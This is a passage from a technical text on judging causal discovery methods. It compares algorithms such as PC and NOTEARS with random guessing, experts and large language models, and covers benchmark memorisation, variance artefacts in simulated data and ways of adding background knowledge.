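The number of links a guesser gets right follows the hypergeometric distribution, so Petersen can calculate how often a guesser would do as well as an algorithm. In the 10-variable example, a guesser gets eight or more of the 15 links right about one time in twenty, so an algorithm that returns 15 links should get at least eight right before anyone attributes its success to more than luck. In small graphs, even a perfect result may not be convincing. With unlimited data, PC finds all five of the school's links, but a guesser who picks five of the six pairs has a one in six chance of doing the same.

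Petersen compares random guessing to the untreated plot in a fertiliser trial. Papers on causal discovery usually compare a new algorithm only with older ones, which can't show whether any of them works. Petersen gives the guesser the same number of links as the algorithm, which matters because the number of links affects the score. *Assumption violations in causal discovery* instead uses a baseline that puts the variables in random order and includes each possible arrow with probability one half. With 10 variables, that gives 22.5 links on average and an expected F1 of about 0.40 if 15 links are real, compared with 0.33 for a guess with 15 links.

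She then tested PC on simulated data that suit it, with linear effects, normal noise and no hidden causes. The data had 10 variables and 400 cases. The table shows averages over many random graphs.

| | PC, 15 true links | Guessing | PC, 30 true links | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of links | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Recall of links | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Structural Hamming distance | 10.1 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
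| Precision of arrow directions | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

PC's precision is nearly the same for sparse and dense true graphs, but it is far above guessing only for the sparse ones. In the dense graphs, which had 30 links, PC returned 13 on average, and guessing was at least as precise in about one comparison in eight. PC was much less reliable about directions. Even in the sparse graphs, where its average looks excellent, guessing did at least as well in 27% of the comparisons because the score varied so much between graphs. Petersen recommends reporting that spread along with the mean.

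### When the test data give away the answer

Simulated data have the advantage that the researcher wrote the equations and so knows the true graph. But the equations can leave clues that real data don't have. In a typical simulation, each variable is the sum of contributions from its causes plus fresh noise, so variance tends to build up from causes to effects. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that sorting the variables from smallest variance to largest nearly recovers the causal order.

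In the school example, if the variables are rescaled so that all four noise terms have variance 1, the variances are 1 for Skill, 1.56 for Tutoring, 2.08 for Exam and 5 for Recommendation, so they increase in causal order. In the original units every variance is 1, so the variances don't indicate the order, even though the causal relationships are the same.

Reisach and colleagues measure how well variance reveals causal order by the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with a smaller variance to one with a larger variance. A share of 1 means that sorting by variance gives the causal order, and 0.5 means that variance carries no information about it. In simulations with settings like those of earlier papers, the average share was above 0.94 because the size of each coefficient was drawn from between 0.5 and 2. Two-thirds of the coefficients were therefore larger than 1, and a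 variable with a single cause and a coefficient larger than 1 always has a larger variance than its cause.

Reisach and colleagues tested how far this clue alone would go by writing a deliberately simple method, *sortnregress*. It sorts the variables by variance, regresses each one on those before it, and drops the weak coefficients. On the raw simulated data, it did about as well as NOTEARS and a related algorithm, GOLEM. On standardised data, NOTEARS did far worse and sortnregress did no better than a random order. In a real dataset of signalling molecules in immune cells, the share of sortable paths was 0.57, so the clue was almost absent.

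Standardising doesn't remove every clue to causal direction. In a chain X → Y → Z where both coefficients and all three noise variances are 1, the correlation is 0.71 between X and Y and 0.82 between Y and Z, whatever the units. The second is higher because the noise added at each step is a smaller share of the variance further down the chain. Someone who knows how the simulation draws its numbers can therefore guess the direction of a chain with better than even odds, although the reversed chain is Markov equivalent. Reisach and colleagues also mention a climate competition in which ordinary regressions on the raw data beat the discovery algorithms, because the size of a coefficient happened to indicate whether a causal link existed.

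Some researchers have adopted both checks. Deng, Lee and Aragam (2026), in *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization*, test a method from the same family as NOTEARS on standardised data and compare it with random guesses. Readers of older papers have to allow for missing checks themselves, because a high score for a least-squares method on unstandardised simulated data is weak evidence that the method works.

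Simulations remain useful, and Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that only they let researchers control exactly which assumptions hold. But they object that researchers often test a method only on data that satisfy its own assumptions, and choose the settings themselves while hoping their method will do best. Making the data more realistic doesn't necessarily help. RealCause, a tool for testing methods that estimate effects, fits a model to real data and generates new data with a known effect. Its published error was 0.17 on a true average effect of 4.02. When Poinsot and colleagues reran it on the same dataset with 20 random seeds, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77, and the ranking of the methods under test changed with the seed.

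### One dataset used again and again

Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on causal discovery from major machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. A fifth used only purely synthetic data. Most of the others included some real data, but 80% of the real datasets had 20 variables or fewer. In 35% of the papers with real data, the only real dataset was the immune cell dataset often called Sachs, after the first author of the 2005 study that produced it.

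Every paper with simulated data used structural scores, such as Hamming distance. Fewer than 10% scored predictions of interventions, on either simulated or real data. Even when a real dataset included interventions, papers left them out of the scoring 89% of the time.

The immune-cell data include several interventions, but most researchers score algorithms against a consensus graph instead. That graph is a doubtful ground truth because it doesn't fully match the one in the 2005 study, often leaves out feedback loops, and varies from paper to paper. Brouillard and colleagues, including Karen Sachs, who led the 2005 study, add that the best reported Hamming distances have stalled at around 12, so the dataset is no longer much help in telling good methods from bad ones.

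Petersen ran five algorithms on these data, using a version of the graph with 11 variables and 20 arrows. For each algorithm she also simulated 1,000 guesses with the same number of links:

| Algorithm | Links returned | Hamming distance | Average distance of a guess | Share of guesses at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 24 | 23 | 31.5 | 0.1% |
| NOTEARS | 16 | 22 | 27.1 | 5% |
| LiNGAM | 33 | 30 | 34.4 | 8% |
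| GES | 30 | 30 | 34.2 | 11% |
| BOSS (a search over causal orders) | 32 | 35 | 35.2 | 51% |

An empty graph would have a distance of 20, one point for each missed arrow, which is lower than any of the five. The distance favors graphs with few links because every wrong link adds a point. NOTEARS has the lowest distance partly because it drew the fewest links. PC did better than NOTEARS when each was compared with guesses that had the same number of links, which is probably the fairer comparison.

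None of this shows that PC's graph would be much use to a biologist, who would have to correct 23 arrows to reach the consensus. But the consensus may itself be wrong in places. Comparing the algorithms' predictions with the results of the interventions would avoid that problem. The study of flowering time in *Arabidopsis* did something similar with mutant plants and had four successes out of nine. To judge that result, one would need to know how often mutants of randomly chosen genes flower at a different time, which is Petersen's question again.

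### Algorithms compared with experts

The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs, provides another dataset in which researchers are confident of the true effect. Patients in its placebo group who took their pills regularly died less often than those who didn't. Placebo pills shouldn't prevent deaths, so the true effect of taking them is presumably zero, and the difference must come from other ways in which the patients differed. A good choice of adjustment variables should make the difference in death rates disappear.

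*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* shows what experts achieved through adjustment. In one analysis, the estimated difference in the risk of death was 9.6 percentage points without adjustment, 1.5 after adjusting for factors recorded at the start of the trial, and 0.01 after also adjusting for changes in patients' health during the trial. Another way of modelling adherence gave 11.6, 6.4 and 4.5. The intervals around these estimates are wide. The interval for the unadjusted estimate of 9.6 runs from −7.0 to 28.9, which includes zero, so an estimate can be compatible with no effect and still be badly biased.

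Gururaghavendran and Murray (2024), in *Can algorithms replace expert knowledge for causal inference?*, asked how well a novice would do by letting algorithms choose the adjustment variables. They ran four algorithms, including PC and FCI, on 39 characteristics measured at the start, plus adherence and death. They varied the significance level of the tests from 0.001 to 0.20 and gave the algorithms either no background knowledge or a rough time order. Seventeen combinations of settings produced 15 different sets of adjustment variables.

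Adjusting for the starting values of these variables removed about 36% of the bias, about as much as in earlier published analyses. When the researchers also took changes during the trial into account, the algorithms' choices left more bias than the experts' choices did. Only about half of the analyses were compatible with no effect. Gururaghavendran and Murray advise people unfamiliar with these algorithms not to use them without expert help.

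The study tests the algorithms as a way to select variables for adjustment, which is a narrower task than discovering a whole graph. The researchers ran the algorithms on many random resamples of the data, but combining the results often produced graphs with loops, which don't give a clear set of adjustment variables. They therefore adjusted for every characteristic that appeared as a possible cause of adherence or death in at least one resample, ignoring most of the arrows the algorithms drew. A novice using the algorithms would still have to make many decisions like this one.

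A comparison in Denmark went better for the algorithm. In *Constructing Causal Life-Course Models* (2023), two experts drew a diagram of how events over the lives of Danish men might lead to depression and heart disease. The researchers ran temporal PC, a version of PC that accounts for when each variable was measured, on the same data, which covered 22 variables and 3,145 men. They tuned it to return 30 links, as many as the experts had drawn.

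The two diagrams shared ten links. Two random sets of 30 links among the 231 possible pairs would share about four, and Petersen calculates that they would share ten or more only about twice in a thousand tries. The algorithm was especially good at finding links the experts had been confident about. The shared links had the same direction in both diagrams, except for one that the algorithm left undirected. The agreement on direction is less impressive because the algorithm was given the time order.

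The other 20 links the algorithm returned might be mistakes, or causes the experts had overlooked. The researchers reviewed them afterwards and judged most of them plausible, but people can find a reason for almost any link once they have seen it. *Contribution of Structure Learning Algorithms in Social Epidemiology* (Colineaux, Lepage and colleagues, 2025) warns that this kind of checking easily becomes circular, because experts adjust the output to fit what they already believe and then count the result as confirmation.

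Colineaux and colleagues studied what determines whether adults in the Paris region see a doctor. Two experts proposed that all 11 variables in the data affected whether a person had seen a general practitioner or certain specialists in the past year. Regressions on data from 3,006 people kept five of these links: age, gender, health insurance, chronic disease and self-rated health. The researchers then ran three algorithms on 1,000 resamples each and kept any link that appeared in at least 5% of them.

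One algorithm found all of these except age, and the other two found only gender, insurance and chronic disease. No algorithm linked age to seeing a doctor, although in the regression people over 75 had more than twice the odds of people under 30. Two algorithms also drew the arrow between gender and seeing a doctor backwards, as if seeing a doctor caused a person's gender. When the researchers specified that age, gender and origin couldn't be effects of anything else in the data, several arrows changed direction and the graphs looked more like the experts' diagram.

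Colineaux and colleagues point out that the regressions aren't a ground truth either. The regressions started from the experts' list and kept the statistically significant links, so they may include links that aren't causal. For a second outcome, visits to specialists who usually require a referral, one algorithm found the same eight links as the regressions. After the researchers added the constraints on direction, the algorithm dropped the links with gender and education, so correcting some arrows can change which other links an algorithm keeps.

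### What a user can check

People who apply causal discovery to a new problem usually have no known graph to compare the result with. Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed its use in medical research and found no standard way of validating the results. In more than 20% of the studies they reviewed, the researchers noted that their samples were small. Users can still find many faults in a returned graph without knowing the true one.

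For NOTEARS and other least-squares methods, the quickest check is to change the units and run the method again. An arrow that reverses reflects the units rather than the school. Reisach and colleagues ask researchers to report whether they standardised their data, so that readers can judge whether the units influenced the arrows.

Another check is to run the algorithm on many resamples, each drawn at random from the original cases with replacement, and count how often each link and arrow appears. Suppose the school has 300 students, and that the correlations in its sample match the true ones. PC would lose the link between Tutoring and Exam in roughly half of the resamples, and the arrows into Skill would appear or disappear depending on whether that link was found. Running PC on 1,000 resamples would show the user that the diagram depends on a borderline test result, which a single run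 would not reveal.

A stable result can still be wrong. In the example of parents' income, where a hidden cause nearly cancels an effect of 0.40, a test on 1,000 people misses the remaining correlation nine times in ten. The absence of a link from 90% of the resamples looks like strong evidence that there is no effect, but resampling measures the influence of chance and can't reveal errors that every resample shares.

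Trying other algorithms and settings can reveal some of these errors. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, describe the choice of algorithm as dizzying, with no clear best one, which is a good reason not to rely on a single method. The algorithms should differ in their assumptions. PC and GES both assume that there are no hidden common causes, so their agreement is no evidence that none exist. FCI, which allows for them, would be a more useful comparison. If the user wants to estimate an effect rather than learn the graph, the best summary is the range of estimates from the different graphs, because graphs that differ in many arrows can still give the same estimate.

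A user can also test the graph on data that the algorithm didn't use. The shuffling test of Eulig and colleagues would be too easy to pass on the original data, because the algorithm chose its graph to match the independences in those data. Petersen suggests splitting the data, if there are enough cases, and using one part to find the graph and the other to test it.

Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, hold back variables instead of cases. They run the algorithm without X and again without Y, use the two results together to predict how X and Y are related, and check the prediction against the data. Suppose the run without Y returns X → Z with a correlation of 0.5, and the run without X returns Z → Y with a correlation of 0.6 and no hidden common cause. X can then affect Y only through Z, since otherwise X would be a hidden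 common cause of Z and Y in the run without X. The correlation of X and Y should therefore be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If it is 0.50 in the data, at least one of the runs was wrong.

Time order is probably the most useful check, because it requires so little knowledge. As Zhu and colleagues explain, the algorithms have no information about which variables can't be effects of the others, so they may return arrows that nobody who knew the subject would accept. Supplying the time order at the start prevents such arrows, but it is worth running the algorithm once without it to count them. If about half of the arrows whose direction the user knows point backwards, the directions of the other arrows deserve no more trust than a coin toss.

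Reversing the backward arrows after the search does not restore a missing link. In the diagram that PC returned for 300 students, Tutoring and Exam both pointed to Skill. Suppose an analyst reverses those two arrows and directs the remaining links by time. No arrow now points backward in time, but the link between Tutoring and Exam is still missing, so the diagram implies that tutoring has no effect on marks. The backward arrows resulted from that missing link. To recover it, the analyst has to give the algorithm the time order and run the search again, so that when it tests whether tutoring affects the exam, it no longer holds fixed the teacher's letter, which came later.

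## Asking a language model for the graph

Anyone who reads the names of the school's four variables can guess most of their order in time, which PC lacked. A large language model, a program trained on text to predict the next word, can do the same. An analyst types in the names, perhaps with a description of each, and asks which variables cause which. The model gets none of the school's records, so its answer depends on what people have written about tutoring, exams and recommendation letters. The result is like a quick literature review, except that the analyst can't see which studies the answer came from.

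The variable names and the records therefore supply different information about the graph. With unlimited data, PC found that Skill has no direct effect on Recommendation, but it couldn't direct any of the five remaining links. A language model could probably direct all five from the names. But nobody has published anything about how this teacher writes letters, and a model that follows common opinion might well add an arrow from Skill to Recommendation. The names also don't show that stronger students take more tutoring at this school, since weaker students may take more at another.

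A model can also draw more diagrams than people have time to draw. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) describes a method for evaluating changes in hospital care that needs a separate diagram for every patient. GPT-5-mini drafts the diagrams, which average 14 variables and 21 arrows. A diagram of that size leaves about 70 pairs of variables unconnected, too many for a panel of doctors to discuss for every patient.

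### What each way of asking costs

The approach that needs the fewest prompts is to ask for the whole graph at once. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, ask for two lists, one of arrows the graph should contain and one of arrows it shouldn't. They send the same prompt five times and keep only what appears in all five answers. This filter keeps an arrow that the model gives 80% of the time only about a third of the time, and it doesn't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

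Asking about one pair of variables at a time makes each question easier, but the number of questions grows quickly with the number of variables, and the answers may not fit together. A model can answer that A causes B, that B causes C and that C causes A, which no DAG allows. Questions about pairs also make it hard to tell direct causes from indirect ones. The right answer to "Does rain make the pavement slippery?" is yes, but in a diagram that includes wetness, no arrow goes directly from rain to slipperiness.

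In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) deal with unstable answers by asking about each direction of each pair ten times and accepting a label if at least seven answers agree. Another prompt then checks the decision against general rules, for example that a clinical measurement can't cause a patient's age.

A breadth-first search needs fewer prompts. The researcher starts with a few variables, asks the model which others each one affects, and then asks the same about those. Another option is to ask only for a list of the variables in causal order. Such a list can't contain a loop, and rain comes before slipperiness whether its effect is direct or not. But an order only rules out backward arrows. In the school example it would leave six possible arrows, and the researcher would need the records to find that one of them is missing.

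| Way of asking | Prompts for 4 variables | For 11 | For 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph or order, once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Breadth-first, about one per variable | 4 | 11 | 63 |
| Each pair once | 6 | 55 | 1,953 |
| Each pair in both directions, ten times | 120 | 1,100 | 39,060 |

### Graphs the models had already seen

Much of the later work starts from *Causal reasoning and large language models*, which Emre Kıcıman, Amit Sharma and two colleagues published in 2023. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 standard causal questions about one pair of variables at a time. *CausalChat* (Zhang, Kota and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models had excellent success rates on benchmarks with known answers.

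Since then, researchers have asked whether the models had simply seen the benchmarks in training. The fullest case that they had is *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025), which Sharma also co-wrote. The team tested GPT-4 on six networks from a public collection that researchers have used since the 1990s. Given only a network's name, GPT-4 listed the variables perfectly for three of the six. When it was also given the variables, it returned every arrow of the three smallest networks.

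The first result is the stronger evidence of memorisation, because nobody can work out a network's variable names from its title. By contrast, someone who had never seen Asia, a small network about lung disease, would still draw an arrow from smoking to lung cancer. GPT-4's memory was also incomplete. It listed all the variables of the larger networks Child and Alarm, but its F1 scores for their arrows were only 0.44 and 0.49.

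Other models have memorized less. Tench and Demeester asked gpt-5-nano to reproduce several networks from memory. Its answer for Asia was almost perfect, but its answers shared only two of 15 arrows with another network and none with a third, and it returned an empty list for Alarm.

In November 2026, Batool and colleagues gave three language models the names of datasets and the titles of their papers, and asked for the variables in each dataset. GPT-4o listed all 11 variables in the Sachs immune-cell data, while Qwen3-14B listed eight and Qwen3-8B six. On five less famous datasets, no model listed more than four, and most listed one or none. This makes it hard to trust a language model's score on Sachs, which many papers on causal discovery use.

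Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs that experts had drawn more recently and tested a model whose training text ended before the graphs appeared. The table gives F1 scores for two ways of asking the model and for the best algorithm that used only data. Where the original data weren't available, they simulated data from the experts' graph.

| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Pair by pair | Breadth-first | Best algorithm on data |
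|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 19 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 138 | too costly to run | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Breadth-first asking had scored 0.93 on Asia. GPT-4-Turbo, a later model, did about as well on the new graphs as the earlier one.

Petersen's comparison with guessing also applies here. The pairwise method had a precision of 0.17 on the Alzheimer's graph, about the same as arrows drawn at random would have, since 19 of the 110 possible arrows are in the graph. It also returned about 35 arrows, nearly twice as many as the experts drew, as one would expect if it counted indirect effects as direct ones. Breadth-first asking had a precision of 0.69 on the same graph, far above chance.

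Lost memory may not explain the whole fall from 0.93 to 0.56. The Alzheimer's graph kept any arrow that at least two of five experts had drawn. The experts' individual graphs differed a great deal, so a sixth expert would probably also score well below 1.

Descriptions of the variables can matter more than the model. Batool and colleagues report that on a graph about filtering milk, GPT-4o scored 0.07 without descriptions and 0.72 with them. A good description may explain an obscure abbreviation or reveal part of the answer.

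### Reading causes out of research papers

An analyst can give a language model a text and ask for the causal graph the text describes, instead of relying on what the model absorbed in training. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, tested this on 292 published papers, each built around one causal diagram. The diagrams averaged 25 variables and 37 arrows. The researchers removed each diagram and explicit references to it, told the model how many variables to find, and used another language model to score the result.

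Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, did best, with an F1 of 0.535 for variables and arrows together. GPT-5.2 scored 0.510, Gemini 3 Pro 0.501, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 0.295. Scores were about half as high on the papers that mentioned the fewest of their variables as on those that mentioned most of them. Giving the models the names of all the variables barely helped, and Opus 4.5 reached 0.551 on the arrows.

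Saklad and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at causal reasoning, but some of the errors may have another cause. The models almost never reversed an arrow, and 85 to 90% of the arrows they drew had some support in the text, but only 17 to 33% were in the paper's diagram. Much of that gap may come from which causal statements the researchers chose to draw. People also differ over what to draw. In the inflation study, two research assistants turned the same answer into identical diagrams only half the time. But the models also missed plain statements. One paper explained that sunshine, rainfall and farmland are basic conditions for agriculture, and its diagram had an arrow from each to grain output, but DeepSeek R1 drew none of the three.

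A model can also search a library before answering, which engineers call retrieval. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, collected more than 2,500 papers about walking in people with this condition. They left out the two papers containing the graphs that they used as ground truth. For each pair of variables, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to choose a direction or no link, with or without passages from the library. These are the F1 scores from November 2026:

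| Method | Energy used in walking (11 variables, 30 arrows) | Walking pattern after surgery (8 variables, 16 arrows) |
|---|---|---|
| PC, from patient data | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with descriptions | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| The same with retrieved summaries (RAPTOR) | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| The same with a network of linked facts (LightRAG) | 0.79 | 0.63 |

On the first task, the model's graph without retrieval needed 28 corrections to match the experts', hardly better than the 30 an empty graph would need. With the summaries, it needed 12. On the second task, every form of retrieval lowered the F1 score. Adding more passages didn't reliably help. Batool and colleagues suggest that extra passages bring in irrelevant material, and note that papers often report associations or indirect effects, which don't justify a direct arrow. The library may also include other work by the researchers who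 drew the two graphs, in which case the first result would be better than could be expected in a field with no such graph.

### Should a model's answer decide an arrow?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that a language model's output should never determine whether an arrow in a causal graph exists or which way it points.

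One theoretical argument against asking a language model for the graph is that the model predicts each word from all the words before it, while a causal diagram relates each variable only to its direct causes. In a sentence about rain that wets the ground and makes people walk carefully, the model uses the word "rained" to predict "carefully", even though only the wet ground directly causes the careful walking. This argument seems weak because it compares the order of words with the order of causes. An expert also speaks one word after another and can still be right about the causes.

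Their practical arguments are better. They report that models' answers change with the order of words in a text, the amount of irrelevant detail and the distance between mentions of the two things in question. They also argue that researchers can inflate scores through the prompt, for example by including a sentence such as "Gene X causes Disease Y", which the model only has to repeat. They doubt that data will correct a model's mistakes. On 14 small networks, they gave GPT-4 background text from sources such as Wikipedia, then fed its answers to algorithms designed to balance them against data. Most of the wrong arrows remained in the algorithms' output.

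Wu and colleagues would let a language model suggest where a search algorithm should look, provided that a score computed from the data determines the final choice. But several graphs often score equally well. The ten diagrams that PC left for the school all fit the records equally well, so somebody still has to decide whether Skill comes before Tutoring. Their method also gives the language model more influence than the principle allows. Before the search starts, it removes pairs that the model rates as unlikely, and when a loop appears, it asks the model which arrow to change.

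Others treat the model as a fallible expert. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Bauer and colleagues thought that models could already answer questions from existing causal knowledge, like "combined domain experts", but couldn't yet discover new knowledge. Srivastava and colleagues add that recall alone would still be useful, because most scientific studies mix familiar variables with new ones. Li and Russo use the model's answers only to choose the direction of links that the data already support, and let strong statistical evidence overrule those answers.

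Both sides agree that language models make mistakes, but they disagree about whether anyone will catch them. A method like Li and Russo's can reject mistakes that contradict the data. A reversed arrow between Skill and Tutoring doesn't contradict the data, but a teacher who checks the five arrows would see it immediately. Nobody is likely to check the thousands of arrows in diagrams that a model draws for individual patients.

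### Telling recall from reasoning

A language model that only recalls published graphs will fail on a system that nobody has described, so it matters whether a good score comes from recall or from reasoning. Researchers have tried several ways to tell the two apart.

The most direct test uses graphs or events from after the model's training date. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites a 2024 test built on news that the models hadn't seen, in which even the best models of the time did significantly worse. Such tests go out of date as new models train on newer text. If a new graph consists mostly of old facts, a good score on it still shows little more than that the model has read widely.

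Hiding the names is easier to repeat but harder to interpret. *DMCD* (2026) replaced the variable names in a chemical plant benchmark with X1, X2 and so on, and gave the model no descriptions of them. A model that works from meaning would fail this test, but so would a model that had memorised the graph, because it needs the names to recognise which graph to recall. *DMCD* wrongly assumed that a model with a memorised graph would still reproduce it. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) has the same problem. It gave a model only the names or only the descriptions, and took the resulting increase in errors as strong evidence against memorisation.

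A test with meaningless variable names is informative if the model also gets data to work with. Zhang, Kota and colleagues describe an early test of this kind, in which models had to work out causes from correlations stated in plain language. The models did about as well as chance. The strongest models of 2026 do much better when they can also experiment. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave models variables with random names and a budget for observations and experiments, and asked for the direct causes of one outcome. GPT-6 Astra and two other models ran controlled experiments without being told to. GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right set of causes every time, and the other two did so 60% and 53% of the time.

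So the claim that language models cannot discover causality no longer holds for a model that can intervene, at least in simulations with no hidden variables. The result doesn't show how far to trust the same model when it has only variable names. The scores in this section for models given only names come from older or smaller models, so they may understate what GPT-6 Astra could do.

The most revealing test would use familiar names for a system that contradicts common belief. For example, two schools could have the same four variables, but in one the teacher writes the letter after the exam, and in the other the letter comes first and encourages students to work harder. A model that sees only the names must give both schools the same graph, and will be wrong about at least one. The schools' records are enough to distinguish them, by the same test that ruled out the colleague's diagram in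 which the letter came first. Given the second school's records, a model that reasons from evidence should move the letter before the exam, while one that relies on recall would leave it after.

### The model as a drafting partner

CausalChat, a program Zhang and colleagues built around GPT-4, lets the user decide on every arrow. The user starts with a hand-drawn diagram or the output of an algorithm, then clicks on a link that seems doubtful. The program sends GPT-4 ten questions about the link, five in each direction, such as whether more people in poor health cause lower life expectancy. GPT-4 rates each claim from 1 to 4, and a chart shows the ratings for the two directions side by side. The general claim that poor health affects life expectancy got a 4, and the reverse got a 2.

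If neither direction gets a high rating, the user can ask for possible confounders. In one of the paper's examples, an epidemiologist doubts the arrow she drew from a county's education level to how many opioids doctors prescribe there. Both directions get middling ratings, and GPT-4 suggests that socioeconomic status affects both education and prescribing.

Zhang and colleagues invited three specialists, in health policy, exposure science and environmental epidemiology, to try the program in separate video calls. Each received the same diagram about opioid deaths, with two undirected links and one arrow pointing the wrong way, and was asked to correct it and then think of factors to add. Planting an error is a sensible way to test a drafting tool, since one that only makes people more confident in a bad diagram would be worse than none. But three people and one diagram are too few to estimate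 how often the program would lead a specialist to a wrong arrow.

That risk is real because GPT-4 can generate a reason for almost any arrow. When the program prompted it to explain how worse health in a county could lead to longer lives, the output described the idea as counterintuitive and then listed ways it could happen, such as better access to healthcare. An analyst who reads only the explanation for the direction they already favour will find it convincing.

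Asking for missing variables is safer than asking for arrows. If a model suggests an irrelevant confounder, the analyst loses a few minutes. Overlooking the ambitious parents could double the school's estimate. The analyst still has to check when each suggested variable happened, because a list of variables related to both tutoring and exam marks could include the teacher's letter, and adjusting for that would make tutoring look harmful.

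## Combining knowledge, algorithms and experiments

Knowledge such as the time order of the variables helps more during the search than after it, because correcting the arrows afterwards doesn't restore a link that the algorithm wrongly deleted. Methods for including this knowledge differ mainly in how they handle disagreements between the person and the data.

### Rules the algorithm must obey

Several programs let the user impose rules, such as a time order, a required arrow or a forbidden link. These rules override the test results and reduce computation, because the program doesn't have to test what a rule has settled. The table shows what PC would return from unlimited school data if it applied various rules without checking them.

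| Rule | True? | Diagrams left | Effect of Tutoring on Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 | −0.11, 0, 0.30 or 0.60 |
| The full time order | yes | 1 | 0.30 |
| No link between Skill and Recommendation | yes | 2 | −0.19 or 0 |
| No link between Skill and Tutoring | no | 1 | 0.60 |
| Tutoring comes before Skill | no | 7 | −0.11, 0 or 0.60 |

A true rule can make the result worse, as Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery*. PC normally deletes the link between Skill and Recommendation after finding them independent given Tutoring and Exam. It records which variables it held fixed and uses that record to decide that neither Tutoring nor Exam is a collider. If a rule deletes the link at the start, there is no record. The popular packages pcalg and causal-learn then act as if nothing had to be held fixed, so they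 would draw arrows from Recommendation into both Tutoring and Exam. The current version of Tetrad avoids this error, but without a record it never draws a collider, even where there is one. In most of the settings that Schubert and colleagues tried, giving these packages more true knowledge made their graphs less accurate.

Their own version of PC skips the pair, searches for the other links, and then looks for variables that make the pair independent. If it finds none, it keeps the link despite the rule. With the false rule about Skill and Tutoring, it would keep the link and return the same ten diagrams as PC with no rules.

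A program that applies an expert's rules without checking them can get every link wrong. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) describes a variable that causes three others, and an expert who wrongly says it is connected to nothing. PC must hold that variable fixed to find that the other three are not directly linked, but the expert's rule prevents this. However much data it has, PC returns three false links and misses the three true ones.

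False rules about direction are harder to detect, because the records fit the school diagram equally well whichever way the arrow between Skill and Tutoring points. So it makes sense to drop a rule forbidding a link when the data contradict it, and to impose a direction only when the reason is as strong as a date showing which came first.

Direction rules also affect some algorithms more than others. In PC, knowing the order of two variables can determine the direction of other links. Chowdhury, Rashid and Terejanu (2023) tested rules on NOTEARS in *Evaluation of Induced Expert Knowledge in Causal Structure Learning by NOTEARS*. Telling the algorithm about arrows that exist helped more than telling it about arrows that don't, but on average the rules didn't correct more mistakes than expected.

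A softer option is to give an algorithm that scores whole diagrams a *prior*, which is extra credit for diagrams that the expert thinks likely. With 300 students, the wrong diagram with arrows into Skill beat the true one by about one point. If a teacher thinks tutoring is nine times as likely to affect marks directly as not to, that prior would add ln 9 = 2.2 points to the true diagram and put it ahead. Hiremath and colleagues object that the evidence grows with the sample while the prior stays the same size, so one or the other usually dominates. That seems more like a merit than a fault, since an opinion should count for less as evidence accumulates. But the ten diagrams that fit the school's records equally well always get the same score from the data, so the prior alone decides among them, however large the sample.

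### Guesses that only set the order of the tests

Hiremath and colleagues want a method that still works when the expert is wrong. In their framework, Guess2Graph, an expert guesses the whole graph and the algorithm uses the guess only to decide which links to test first, so every deletion depends on a test.

The order matters because PC tests a link by holding fixed the neighbours of the two variables. Each false link adds a neighbour, so PC runs more tests on the true links, and any of these tests may wrongly find independence and remove a true link. Guess2Graph therefore starts with the links that the expert thinks are false. If the guess is right, those links are removed early and the true ones go through fewer tests.

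The framework comes in two versions. PC-Guess keeps PC's routine of testing all pairs with nothing held fixed, then with one variable held fixed, and so on. The other, gPC-Guess, finishes all the tests on one pair before moving to the next, so it can act on the guess sooner. Hiremath and colleagues prove that:

- with enough data and reliable tests, both versions find the right links, however bad the guess is;
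- in a sample of any size, the chance that gPC-Guess finds exactly the right links rises with the expert's accuracy;
- if the expert is right about each pair at least half the time, this chance is at least as high as when gPC-Guess tests the pairs in random order.

For PC-Guess, the last two results are proved only for each round of tests, because an improvement in one round can make a later round harder. The proofs also assume that the expert's mistakes about different pairs are independent, which is doubtful because a person who misunderstands one variable may get all its links wrong.

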